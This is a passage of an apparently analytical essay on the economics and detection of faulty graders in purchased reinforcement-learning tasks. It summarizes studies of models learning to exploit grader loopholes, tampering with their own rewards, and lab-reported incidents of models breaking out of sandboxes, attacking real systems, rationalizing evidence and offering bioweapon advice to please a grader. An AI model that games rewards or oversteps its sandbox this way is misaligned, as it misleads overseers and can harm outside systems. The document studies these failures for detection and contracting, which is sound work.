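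The lab can bring the 40% down to 4.6% by checking about 204 tasks instead of 60. It will then probably learn that the supply contains faults, but it won't have removed most of them. Even if the lab checks all 400 tasks, of which 20 are faulty, it finds six of the faulty ones on average and trains on the other 14, so the fault rate falls only from 5% to about 3.6%. If reviewers also wrongly reject 5% of the 380 sound tasks, they reject 19 sound tasks along with the six faulty ones, and the vendor can fairly dispute about three quarters of the rejections.

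A lab that recognizes few bad tasks also achieves less by refusing to pay for them. In the earlier single-sale example, a 50% chance of refusal made careful work worthwhile for the seller at a price of $1,200. With a 30% chance, the price has to be $2,000, which is more than the $1,500 that a sound task is worth to the lab.

A lab that checks a sample of tasks can do much better at catching a very careless vendor than at removing the faults from a batch. Suppose 5% of a careful vendor's tasks and 60% of a careless vendor's tasks are faulty, and reviewers recognize 30% of the faults in the tasks they check. If they check 60 tasks from each vendor, they will notice about one fault in the careful vendor's batch and about 11 in the careless one's. If the lab refuses any batch with four or more recognized faults, it will refuse the careless vendor's batch more than 99% of the time and the careful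 vendor's about 1% of the time.

This assumes the 30% applies to every kind of fault, but a vendor may write clear prompts and run stable software without ever attacking its own graders. A lab that relies on blind solves recognizes close to 0% of the resulting false positives, and it would learn little more about them from 6,000 blind solves than from 60. Adding reviewers also helps only if they catch different faults. Three reviewers who each catch 30% will together catch 66% if their catches are independent, but still 30% if they all miss the same faults. A lab with a fixed budget would usually learn more from attacking 60 graders than from another round of blind solves.

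### What a vendor's training trial leaves open

A vendor can also offer its own evidence by training a small open model on a sample of its tasks and showing buyers the scores before and after. A gain would be useful evidence that the software runs and that the tasks can teach a model something, but much weaker evidence that the graders are sound. Scale AI's catalogue gives neither a training result nor a defect rate.

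A model can score respectably even when some of its training examples are wrong. SWE-agent-LM-32B, an open coding model, was trained to imitate 5,016 rollouts that had passed their tasks' tests, and it solved 40.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Rajan later checked 873 of the rollouts that differed from the reference fix and judged 60 of them (6.9%) to be wrong fixes that the tests had accepted. Other model reviews of the same evidence gave figures between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person labeled the cases. The training was supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning, so the model couldn't find a loophole and keep using it for more reward.

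If models tolerate random errors as well as the experiments with faulty graders suggest, a buyer can hardly detect those errors with a training trial. A score of 40% on a benchmark of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points from the choice of tasks alone, which is more than Plesner and colleagues' model lost when they reversed 20% of groups. A vendor whose graders are wrong 20% of the time could therefore publish nearly the same result as a vendor with perfect graders.

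Models can improve even when the rewards are meaningless. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the math score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. A vendor that reported only the 29.1-point gain would seem to have shown that its grader caused all of it. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing results with runs on random rewards, using more than one family of models, and testing on problems published after the model's training data ends. A vendor could do all of this at modest cost with a small model, and buyers could reasonably ask for it.

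Even with those controls, a small model would miss loopholes that it isn't capable of finding. In another experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, eight models could tamper with their own graders, but only two learned to do so from reinforcement learning alone. A vendor that ran its trial with one of those eight, picked at random, would have had a 75% chance of seeing nothing wrong. Results can also vary between runs of the same model. When researchers trained a model against a flawed judge on math problems, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, so a single trial would have had a 50% chance of missing the problem.

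A lab can repeat the trial several times with its own, more capable model, which makes the result more relevant to the training it plans. But a short trial can't reveal an error that the model learns to exploit only after much longer training.

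## When defects appear during training, and which never do

An exploitable error can remain in a grader for a long time without affecting the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens only behavior that the model has already produced, so the model first has to exploit the error, by chance or during an ordinary attempt. The grader then has to reward that behavior often enough for training to make it common. Until then, the flawed task may train the model as well as a sound one would.

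### Why a loophole can lie dormant

Suppose a vendor sells a lab 500 spreadsheet tasks that share a flaw, and the model triggers the flaw once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a delivery test of 128 attempts shows it is

1 − 0.9999^128 = 1.3%

If the lab later has the model attempt each of the 500 tasks 320 times, those 160,000 attempts will trigger the flaw about 16 times on average. The chance that none of them triggers it is about one in nine million.

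The lab could instead run 128 attempts on each of the 500 tasks at delivery. That would almost certainly produce the behavior, but only in about six of the 64,000 attempts, and those would be hidden among the successful ones. A deliberate search depends less on luck. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports that even simple search methods reliably found realistic grader bugs in small experiments.

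A few rollouts that fool the grader by luck may not teach the model to do it again. If half of a task's 64 rollouts pass honestly, a rollout that fools the grader counts for about +0.5, the same as each honest pass, so training doesn't favor it over honest work. On a task where every honest attempt fails, only rollouts that fool the grader are reinforced. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Wu and Tang, consistent with this, in which models could overwrite their own grader. The first attempts failed and the behavior became rarer, but it later came back and succeeded, most readily when honest work earned little reward. A lab that saw the behavior fade might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone away.

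Once training favors the behavior, its growth can look sudden. Suppose each training step (one round of attempts, scores and adjustments to the model) raises the odds of the behavior by 5%. The behavior then takes about 95 steps to go from one attempt in 10,000 to one in 100, and about 95 more to reach one in two. A person who reads 64 attempts after the first 95 steps has a 53% chance of seeing no example of it. The early stage is probably slower, because most steps would contain no example of the behavior to reward.

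### Random and systematic errors

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with systematic ones, which depend on something in the model's response. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, to work out sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Each step used four attempts at each of 64 new questions, and a full run lasted 500 steps. Because they could always compute the right answer, they could damage the grader in one particular way and still track how accurate the model really was. These are the percentages of new questions that the models answered correctly on a single attempt:

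| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Accurate | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Fails correct answers in a common notation | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
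| Passes any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors mostly slowed learning, as the theory based on J predicts, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the grader rejected half of its correct answers. False positives that the models could learn to trigger did much more damage. When the trigger was "Certainly", Qwen mostly added the word to the start of correct reasoning. Once nearly every response passed, the scores no longer differed, so the model's accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. When the trigger was "python", Qwen learned to write something like a program and make up its output, and accuracy fell to 0.6%, far below where it had started.

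A vendor might deliberately build in something like the 10% tolerance, to avoid rejecting answers over rounding. But a tolerance that wide also lets rough estimates pass, and by about step 50 the grader was accepting almost every wrong answer.

Errors that nobody planted can have a similar effect. Plesner and colleagues also tried replacing their unit tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. The best score was 90.0 with the tests themselves, 87.1 with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4 with a 4-billion-parameter one. They ran each model grader only once and can't tell which of its errors lowered the score.

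To see which loopholes a model will adopt, Egashira and colleagues made about 60 different three-word phrases into triggers, one per run. For each phrase they measured how often it appeared at the start and its conditional advantage, which is the average advantage that an accurate grader would give to responses containing it. The number is positive if those responses tend to be better than the model's other attempts at the same question. They show these four as examples:

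| Phrase that earned a pass | Share of responses at the start | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

With "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering. At the start, "Let me verify" was about as strongly associated with wrong answers but only half as common, and the model stopped using it and did nearly as well as with an accurate grader. Egashira and colleagues think such phrases disappear because correct answers seldom contain them, so learning to answer correctly doesn't reinforce them. "Add the first" was also fairly rare, but it spread because it appeared in correct work.

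This offers some reassurance about the spreadsheet example. Even the rarer phrases appeared in one response in 20, about 500 times as often as a behavior that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. Many behaviors that rare will probably disappear, particularly if they interfere with honest work. Those that survive may tend to accompany good work, and these would do less damage but be harder to notice.

A grader's error rate at delivery is a poor guide to whether or when its defects will appear during training. Egashira and colleagues cut a grader's tolerance band in half, so that it accepted wrong answers only above the right one or only below it. The grader accepted fewer wrong answers at first, but the models ended up less accurate than those trained with the full band, probably because the grader now rewarded consistent overestimates or underestimates. A lab that chose between the two graders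 by testing them on a fixed set of answers would have bought the one that produced less accurate models.

The same flaw can also ruin one model's training without affecting another's. A small Qwen model that had already learned to follow instructions never wrote "python" during its run, so the faulty grader didn't harm it. Models also learn to exploit a flaw only if they are rewarded for it reliably. When the grader passed responses containing "python" only half of the time, the models didn't adopt the habit and learned almost normally.

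### How many steps it takes

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured when exploitation begins. They trained Qwen3-4B on instruction-following tasks and health questions, with a larger language model judging each response. In each of eight runs, they added a bonus for responses with one irrelevant feature, such as praise for the response itself. They dated the onset of exploitation to the step when the bonus had clearly made the training score diverge from the judge's ordinary score and the feature was common among high-scoring responses.

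| Feature that earned a bonus | Tasks | Onset | Loss on a test of the same skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessings | Health questions | Step 68 | 4.2 points |
| Certain words | Health questions | Step 91 | 3.0 points |
| Certain words | Instructions | Step 116 | 6.0 points |
| A certain layout | Instructions | Step 301 | 6.0 points |
| Self-praise | Health questions | Step 460 | 11.3 points |
| Self-praise | Instructions | Step 478 | 9.6 points |
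| Blessings | Instructions | Never | |
| A certain layout | Health questions | Never | |

(The losses are relative to a model trained without the bonus.)

"Never" means not before training stopped, and Wang and colleagues suspect that a longer run would have led to exploitation in those two cases too. The onset steps depend somewhat on the thresholds, and the one for layout could reasonably be anywhere from step 301 to step 443.

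Features that correlated with good responses early in training generally had earlier onsets, which agrees with the results for three-word phrases. Raising the bonus for favored words in health answers from 0.3 to 1.0 also moved the onset earlier, from step 133 to step 70. A flaw that adds little to the score may therefore stay hidden longer.

Self-praise took the longest to appear on both sets of tasks and also lowered performance the most on both, leaving the model worse than before training. With only one run per combination, this may be chance, but it gives a lab no reason to assume that tasks are sound because no defect has appeared in the first few hundred steps.

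Defects could also grow quickly after onset. In the main run on health questions, the favored words appeared in 20% of responses at step 93 and 60% at step 111. A lab that read samples only at steps 50 and 150 would have missed the whole transition.

Gupta and Joshi report when defects appeared in three other studies, each with a different type of grader. In the experiment where half of the runs against a flawed math judge collapsed, most of the collapsed models were consistently giving empty answers within about 170 steps. With a rule-based checker for logic puzzles, the training score and the true score diverged from about step 250, and by step 500 they were 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. With a language model fine-tuned to grade math answers, the scores diverged near step 450.

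Earlier training can make defects appear sooner. Gupta and Joshi describe six models that first learned to imitate recorded attempts, 1.2% of which contained reward hacking. Two of the six began hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A lab could create the same conditions by accident if it first uses a vendor's tasks for supervised fine-tuning, because it would collect the attempts that the grader passed, including any that passed through reward hacking.

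The wait in days depends on the task, because a step takes longer on long tasks than on short ones. If a step took an hour, the onsets that Wang and colleagues measured would come between 3 and 20 days into training. A delay of this length is not much of a problem for repeat business, since in the earlier example a vendor whose careless work always comes to light within a quarter needs a premium of only $30 per task. It is a bigger problem for a lab that wants to refuse payment. At an hour per step, a 14-day acceptance period that began with training would cover 336 steps, and self-praise would appear after it had ended.

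A training run can also end before a flaw takes hold. At 256 attempts per step, the number that Egashira and colleagues used, a run with 64 attempts at each of 500 tasks takes 125 steps. Five such runs add up to the 320 attempts per task in the spreadsheet example. But if each run starts from a fresh copy of the model, a flaw that needs 300 steps to take hold never does, even though the model would trigger it about three times per run.

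A flaw that has appeared during training can still go unnoticed. Wang and colleagues built a program that looks for reward hacking by comparing responses from different stages of training, without being told what the bonus was for. Its best version detected the hacking in all six runs and estimated when it began to within 20 steps on average, at a cost of about 5 cents of model use per run. Monitors that judged each stage separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs. The comparison covered only runs in which hacking had occurred, so it doesn't show how often the program raises false alarms.

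### Defects that stay silent

Some graders reward wrong work throughout training, but the model never learns to exploit them. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied the weak unit tests for short Python problems that Gupta and Joshi describe. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of the problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests, about three per problem, or about 105 extra ones. The two versions were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each five times.

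The models trained on the original tests scored 8.37 points higher in training but were 0.20 points less accurate on new problems, which Zhang always scored with the extra tests. The 90% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse, so the weak tests may have done no harm. A lab with only the original tests would have seen only the higher training score, which would have made the vendor's tasks look better than they were.

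The models didn't exploit the weak tests, probably because the wrong programs had no trick in common. They contained ordinary mistakes, of the same kinds that untrained models made. On the problem with the most persistent errors, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different. A wrong program that passed earned the same reward as a correct one that passed, so training didn't favor the wrong one.

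The errors still had some opportunity to spread, because in about 12% of the groups with at least one pass, every program that passed was a false positive. Zhang checked whether the share of such groups grew during the 800-step runs, which used two other small models, and found no growth. This is good evidence that the share did not grow for one of them, a DeepSeek model. For the other, a Llama model, the experiment had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four percentage points.

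Zhang could tell before training which problems would have high rates of false rewards. Zhang took 16 attempts at each problem from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. On problems where this turned up any errors, 45.9% of the rewarded attempts in training were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the rest. But the method needs a second, stricter set of tests. A lab that had one could use it as the grader, and for labs without one the flaw is a credence defect.

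False negatives often go unnoticed for a different reason. They remove a chance to learn but cause no odd behavior. If a grader rejects every correct answer in some subject, the tasks look to the lab like hard ones that its model can't do yet.

Models sometimes find a way around a false negative, which makes the defect visible. When Egashira and colleagues built a grader that rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and its accuracy recovered. When another grader rejected a common notation, Qwen changed its notation and finished only 0.4 points below normal.

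When the model can't work around a defect, the loss can be substantial. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 math responses that a grader had rejected, which found that 38.5% were correct. They also describe a grader that works without reference answers and rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Errors like these would fall mainly on the hard tasks, where they do a lab the most harm.

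These silent defects call for different responses from a buyer. A quality premium cannot deter a flaw that no one discovers, but if the flaw does as little harm as Zhang measured, a lab has little reason to pay for its removal. A false negative on a hard task is worse for the lab, because it paid for a task that did not teach the model the intended skill. The vendor loses nothing, since no one is likely to complain that the model didn't learn it.

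A flaw that the model does exploit can also escape notice. A lab that drops tasks once the model passes them 70% of the time would retire such a task as a success. Sound tasks in the same training run might hide the problem as well. Egashira and colleagues found that using an accurate grader on one step in 10 was enough to prevent most of the loss from a flaw like "Certainly", but the models usually kept the habit and did correct work alongside it. (For "python", they had to use the accurate grader on every second step to prevent a collapse.)

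### What these experiments leave out

The experiments with random errors used mostly small models and mostly mathematics and short programs, and none used long agent tasks. The results in this section have the same limits, though Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiment on a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for 250 steps and found the same pattern. Several of these results also come from a single run or a single pairing of model and judge.

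Longer tasks could make flaws appear sooner or later. If an agent takes 100 actions per attempt and each has a one in 10,000 chance of triggering a flaw, a delivery test of 128 attempts has a 72% chance of triggering it, compared with 1.3% if each attempt were a single action. But a loophole that requires several unusual actions in the right order could be much rarer. A single score at the end of a long attempt also provides less information about which action earned the reward.

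The list of onsets is also biased, because it contains only flaws that researchers planted or eventually recognized. Two of the eight are listed as "never", but the true share of flaws in purchased tasks that never appear during training could be much higher than a quarter.

Each experiment also uses the same model from start to finish, whereas a lab may reuse a task on a stronger model a year later. Gupta and Joshi report that one grader rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% from stronger ones, although nobody was training on its scores. A loophole that the first model never exploited could therefore appear several quarters after the lab paid for the task. If that took a year, a vendor with an insecure contract would have little reason to prevent the loophole.

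## Whether a bad result can be traced to the task that caused it

A finished model that types totals into spreadsheets instead of using formulas could have learned the habit from any of several graders or from the lab's own training recipe. Suppose the training run used 4,000 tasks from ten vendors, and the lab also cut attempts off so early that the model may have learned to take shortcuts. Unless the lab can trace the habit to its source, the chance of catching a vendor at fault stays near zero, however obvious the habit is.

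Labs combine rewards from different sources when they train a model. For example, OpenAI used "reward signals from a variety of sources" to train a version of ChatGPT that it later withdrew (quoted in Willison, 2025). All of these signals adjust the same weights, which contain no record of which task changed them.

### How a training recipe can look like a faulty grader

In *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues reversed a grader's scores at random and measured how far each model's true accuracy fell. Gupta and Joshi cite these losses, which ranged from 0.2 to 30.7 points. The two extremes come from different error rates, but the range is almost as wide at a single rate. When the grader passed 30% of wrong answers and failed 40% of correct ones, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points on competition math problems, Qwen3-1.7B lost 14.7 and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. A lab using this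 grader could therefore conclude that its errors did almost no harm or a lot of harm, depending on which model it trained.

Chance probably explains some of the difference, because the experiments used only one random seed. Llama-3.2-3B even scored 1.6 points higher with these error rates than with much lower ones.

The settings of the training algorithm matter as well. Clipping, for example, limits how far an update can change the probability of an action, typically to between 80% and 120% of what it was. El Mansouri and colleagues left it out of their main experiments but varied it in a 50-step test, in which they trained Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school math problems. These are the model's final accuracies, in percent, for graders with different values of J:

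| Clipping | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 47.0 | 41.8 |
| Standard | 57.0 | 53.8 | 48.5 |
| Very tight | 50.3 | 43.6 | 34.4 |

Standard clipping added 5.7 to 6.8 points compared with none. With the worst grader, going from very tight to standard clipping added 14.2 points, whereas replacing that grader with the best one, under standard clipping, added only 8.4. A lab that saw a score of about 50% could have a fairly good grader and overly tight clipping, or a very poor grader and normal clipping. (The test had no run with an accurate grader, so clipping may help just as much when the grader makes no errors.)

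Other choices by the lab can produce apparent grading errors. Labs usually limit the length of an attempt, and a correct attempt that reaches the limit before giving its answer scores zero, which looks like a false negative to anyone who sees only the scores. Gupta and Joshi note that penalizing attempts that were cut short adds noise to the reward. They also report that the method of extracting the final answer from a response can shift math scores by up to 10 points.

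A grader's own settings can matter even more. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, four configurations of widely used math graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the reference. If a vendor tests its grader under one configuration and the lab runs it under another, they can truthfully give opposite accounts of whether it worked.

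### When a model improves for the wrong reason

A lab can also credit a vendor's tasks for an improvement they didn't cause. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved a Qwen model's math score about three quarters as much as correct rewards did. They attribute the gain to clipping, a rule in the GRPO training algorithm. Once an action has become 20% more likely within a step, further rewards for it have no effect but penalties still do, so random scores make it less likely again on average. An action that the model already takes 90% of the time can't become 20% more likely, so clipping doesn't hold it back in this way. Random rewards therefore tend to strengthen habits the model already has.

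One such habit in Qwen was writing out a program while solving a problem, without running it. The habit's frequency rose from 65% to over 90% under spurious rewards. The increase apparently helped Qwen with math, but the same rewards often didn't improve Llama3 or OLMo2 models.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* explains the gain differently. It found signs that Qwen had seen the test problems before, and it adds that the usual comparison probably understates the untrained model's accuracy. The official chat format lowered the Qwen base model's scores considerably, so part of the apparent gain may come from the model getting used to the format. A version of Qwen already trained to follow instructions improved only marginally.

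Leaked Qwen data can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found a large gain in another model family. An OLMo-2 model went from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% after 500 training steps in which coin tosses decided the rewards. The training "questions" were strings of random tokens, but the prompt still included an instruction to solve a math problem. Without that instruction, the results were very different. The paper interprets this to mean that such training can make an existing ability easier to use.

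If a vendor had sold tasks with this coin-toss grader, its customer might have credited the tasks with a 48-point gain. A lab that pays a quality premium whenever its model improves may be paying the vendor for an improvement due to the state of the lab's own model rather than the quality of the tasks.

### What a clean test would cost

The obvious way to judge a vendor's batch is to train the model with it and without it. Suppose the batch lowers the final score by half a point, and scores of otherwise identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point. To have an 80% chance of detecting the loss at the usual 5% significance level, the lab needs

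2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1/0.5)² ≈ 63 runs with the batch, and 63 without it

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. Erdil and colleagues estimate $480 of computing per task, so a run that uses 4,000 tasks would cost $1.92 million. The whole test would cost about $230 million, while the 400 tasks being tested cost $448,000. If computing were ten times cheaper, the test would still cost about 50 times as much as those tasks.

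The number of runs needed depends heavily on the 1-point spread, which is an assumption. With a spread of half a point, 16 runs of each kind would be enough, at about $58 million. Zhang's runs with weak and strict unit tests suggest a spread of roughly half a point, while those of Plesner and colleagues suggest one above 1 point. Both experiments used short programs, and long agent tasks could have a larger spread than either.

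A lab might compare one run with the batch to one without it. If the batch really lowers the score by half a point, the run with it will score lower only about 64% of the time. The lab may not even be able to do two full-scale runs. *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025), a blog post about why reinforcement learning hasn't sped up AI progress more, argues that companies get only one or a few attempts at their largest runs before they move to a new scale or a new computing cluster. Retraining a smaller model is cheaper, but a smaller model may never find the loophole.

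Testing every vendor also raises the risk of blaming a harmless batch. If all ten batches are harmless and the lab tests each one at the 5% level, it has about a 40% chance of wrongly blaming at least one.

Retraining makes more sense when the damage is large. A 5-point loss would usually show up in a single pair of runs, and the lab could find the batch responsible by leaving out half of the remaining candidates each time, which takes about four rounds with ten vendors. This works only if a single batch caused the loss. If two vendors' graders both reward typed-in totals, leaving out either batch may not remove the behavior, and a lab that tests them one at a time could wrongly rule out both.

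### What the lab's own records can reveal

If the lab kept the rollouts and their scores, it can use them as evidence without retraining the model. For each task, it can compare the average score of attempts in which the model typed in the totals with the average score of the other attempts. Suppose it has 320 attempts at each of 400 tasks, or 128,000 in total, and the model typed in the totals in 1% of them. If those attempts passed 30% of the time and the rest passed 20% of the time, the difference is nearly eight times its standard error, though the real margin is smaller because attempts at the same task aren't fully independent. One run provides thousands of attempts to compare but only one final score, so comparing final scores would require retraining.

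A lab that doesn't yet know which habit to look for can plot each task's pass rate over time, which is a good way to find exploitable errors. If a group of tasks with the same grader suddenly goes from mostly failing to mostly passing, while similar tasks don't, somebody should read attempts from before and after the jump to check whether it came from an exploitable error or from real learning.

The same plots are poor at finding false negatives, because a task that rejects correct attempts looks like a hard task. Random errors are also difficult to see, because they aren't tied to a particular kind of attempt. A habit linked to higher scores isn't always a sign of a defect, either. Attempts with typed-in totals might pass more often because the model types them in only on easy tasks, so attempts have to be compared within each task. Even then, the attempts with typed-in totals may score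 higher because the rest of the work is good.

If the lab finds a faulty line in a grader, it can fix the line and rescore its stored attempts. The scores that change are the ones the fault affected. The vendor can repeat this check without seeing the lab's model or training recipe. The check proves that the grader was wrong and how often, but not that the grader caused the habit in the finished model, since another vendor's tasks may have rewarded the same habit.

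### What labs have traced, and how long it took

The most detailed published case is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After launching GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming, and OpenAI first connected it to the cause only with GPT-5.4, about four months later. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions. Nerdy responses averaged nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

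OpenAI then compared training outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a reward intended to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures. The habit also spread to responses without that personality, although the reward never applied to them. OpenAI thinks reusing model outputs for supervised fine-tuning helped reinforce the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5.

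OpenAI didn't find the cause until GPT-5.5 was already in training, so that model also tended to mention goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding product to suppress the mentions.

The "goblin" habit was unusually easy to trace because anyone can search for the word and the reward applied to only one personality. A mild tendency to type in totals would be harder to trace, because there is no keyword to search for and dozens of graders might each reward it a little.

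Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a much faster response. In February 2026, while training Claude Mythos Preview, the company noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic went back to a version of the model from before these habits appeared, losing three days of training, and changed the environments. A lab can do this without being certain which task was responsible, so it can limit the damage before it finds the cause.

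In another case, Anthropic found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this may teach a model to hide its thinking. It traced the problem to several misconfigurations in its own software for running environments. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for various faults during that time. It also found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer.

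Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5, during tests of its hacking skills, explained away evidence that it had reached the real internet and attacked real systems. Anthropic looked for the source of this biased reasoning in its models and training data going back to the Claude 4 series, and found no definitive root cause. The habit appeared in reinforcement learning rollouts but didn't become more common over a run, so Anthropic thinks its environments don't directly reward it. That inference is reasonable, though the habit could have come from an earlier stage of training.

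In all of these cases, the labs were investigating their own rewards, data and software, and none of the accounts identifies a purchased task as the cause. The cases show that an investigator with full access can sometimes trace a bad result to its cause, but they don't show how often labs trace defects to vendors. Labs also choose which investigations to publish.

### Harm far from the faulty tasks

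The goblins spread from one personality to another, but a faulty task can apparently affect behavior even less related to it. Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments that an earlier model had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In later simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other companies' systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models behaved as badly.

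The comparison with the earlier version of the model is good evidence that the 80 environments caused the change, but it doesn't show which of them mattered or how much harm a few would do in a mix of mostly sound tasks. Anthropic suspects that removing faulty environments prevented worse behavior in its production models. That is plausible, but the company is assessing its own precautions.

When a model behaves badly, it is hard for a lab to know which tasks to check. If a model attacks a server during a security test, investigators will probably start with the security tasks. But the cause could be a set of ordinary coding tasks whose graders accepted hard-coded answers, and nothing about the attack would indicate that.

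### When environments get the blame

A lab can also blame a vendor's tasks for its own mistakes. In *I Don’t Want Your Janky Harness / Environment bro*, Auriel W tells vendors that a lab given a broken environment may think "you ruined my training run and I have to throw your stuff away". That accusation is sometimes fair, but a team has little basis for it if it hasn't closely read its model's attempts at the tasks.

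*Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* discusses a similar argument about the whole industry, that larger reinforcement learning runs have disappointed because labs couldn't get enough good environments, and that progress will speed up once they can. The post is skeptical because labs have been improving their environments all along, and past progress already reflects this. It also considers whether labs have been botching their largest runs because they keep moving to new clusters while growing fast and rushing out releases, but it expects no great jump from fixing this either. The post argues from general trends rather than the records of any run, and from the outside a run with bad environments can look the same as a badly managed one.

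The internet incidents at Anthropic involved evaluation rather than training, but they show how blame can shift after a closer look. An outside partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration left them connected to the internet while the prompts told Claude it had no access. In July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it later concluded that its models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

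Anthropic got part of its evidence by restarting the model partway through the recorded attempts and changing what it saw. Mythos 5's behavior hardly changed when Anthropic made it clearer that the systems were real, and the model stopped only when it saw unambiguous evidence of this. A lab in a dispute with a vendor could use the same technique, repairing the environment and checking whether the model still misbehaves. This would show whether the software or a habit of the model was at fault, but not where in training the habit came from.

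### Why shared blame weakens warranties

When nobody can tell whose mistake spoiled a model, paying vendors according to how well the model turns out gives each one too little reason to test its tasks. *Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmström, 1982) explains that when several people produce something together, each one does all of his own work but gets only a share of the value it adds. In the earlier example, $400 of testing added $780 of value to a task. If ten vendors share the gains equally, the vendor that pays for the testing gets $78 back, so it skips the tests. Giving every vendor the full $780 would fix the incentive, but the lab would pay out $7,800 for a gain of $780.

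A warranty involves only the lab and one vendor, but they are a team in the same sense because the result depends on the care both take. Economists call this double moral hazard. *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (Cooper and Ross, 1985) uses it to explain why warranties usually cover only part of the buyer's loss. A buyer with full cover would have less reason to be careful, like the driver whose garage pays for every breakdown.

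Suppose a bad result wastes the $2,400 of computing that a task uses over its life. The vendor can lower the chance of a bad result by 25 percentage points by spending $400 on tests. The lab can lower it by another 25 points by spending $400 on monitoring the run and checking its settings. Each precaution saves $600 on average, so both are worth taking. If the warranty pays the lab W dollars after a bad result,

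the vendor takes care if 0.25 × W ≥ 400, so W must be at least $1,600

the lab takes care if 0.25 × (2,400 − W) ≥ 400, so W can be at most $800

No payment satisfies both conditions. A full refund of computing costs makes the vendor careful but the lab careless, and without a warranty only the lab is careful. If each precaution cost only $200, any payment between $800 and $1,600 would work. So warranties are more practical for faults that both sides can prevent cheaply, such as crashes, than for loopholes that take many rounds of attacks to find.

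Holmström's solution was to bring in a third party, so that the two sides' losses can add up to more than the damage. Here the vendor might pay the third party $2,400 after a bad result, while the lab gets nothing. Each side would then bear the full loss, so each would take care. But the vendor would also have to pay for bad results that neither side could have prevented, and it would raise its price to cover them. The vendor and the lab would be tempted to settle privately and keep the money owed to the third party. The vendor would still have no way to check a lab's claim that the result was bad.

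A warranty that pays for a proven fault in the grader, rather than for a disappointing model, avoids much of this problem, because the lab's training choices, such as clipping, can't introduce a fault into the vendor's code. The contract would need to specify the grader's version and settings, and the two sides could settle a dispute by rescoring stored attempts. The lab would still have to deal with whatever the model had learned in the meantime.

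## Whether reputation and liability restrain sellers when buyers learn slowly

A lab can encourage a vendor to be careful by making it pay for faults or by threatening not to buy again. How well either works in the task trade is hard to observe, because even the lab often doesn't know which tasks were faulty. Economists have tested both in markets where they could measure quality but buyers couldn't.

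### An experiment with 936 students

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students play buyers and sellers of a service. In each of 16 rounds, a seller posted one price for a cheap version, which cost 2 points to supply, and another for a high-quality version, which cost 6. The buyer saw the prices and decided whether to buy, without knowing which version they needed. Half the buyers needed the high-quality one. The seller then learned which version the buyer needed and chose which to supply and which price to charge. A sufficient version was worth 10 points to the buyer and an insufficient one was worth nothing. Anyone who didn't trade got 1.6 points.

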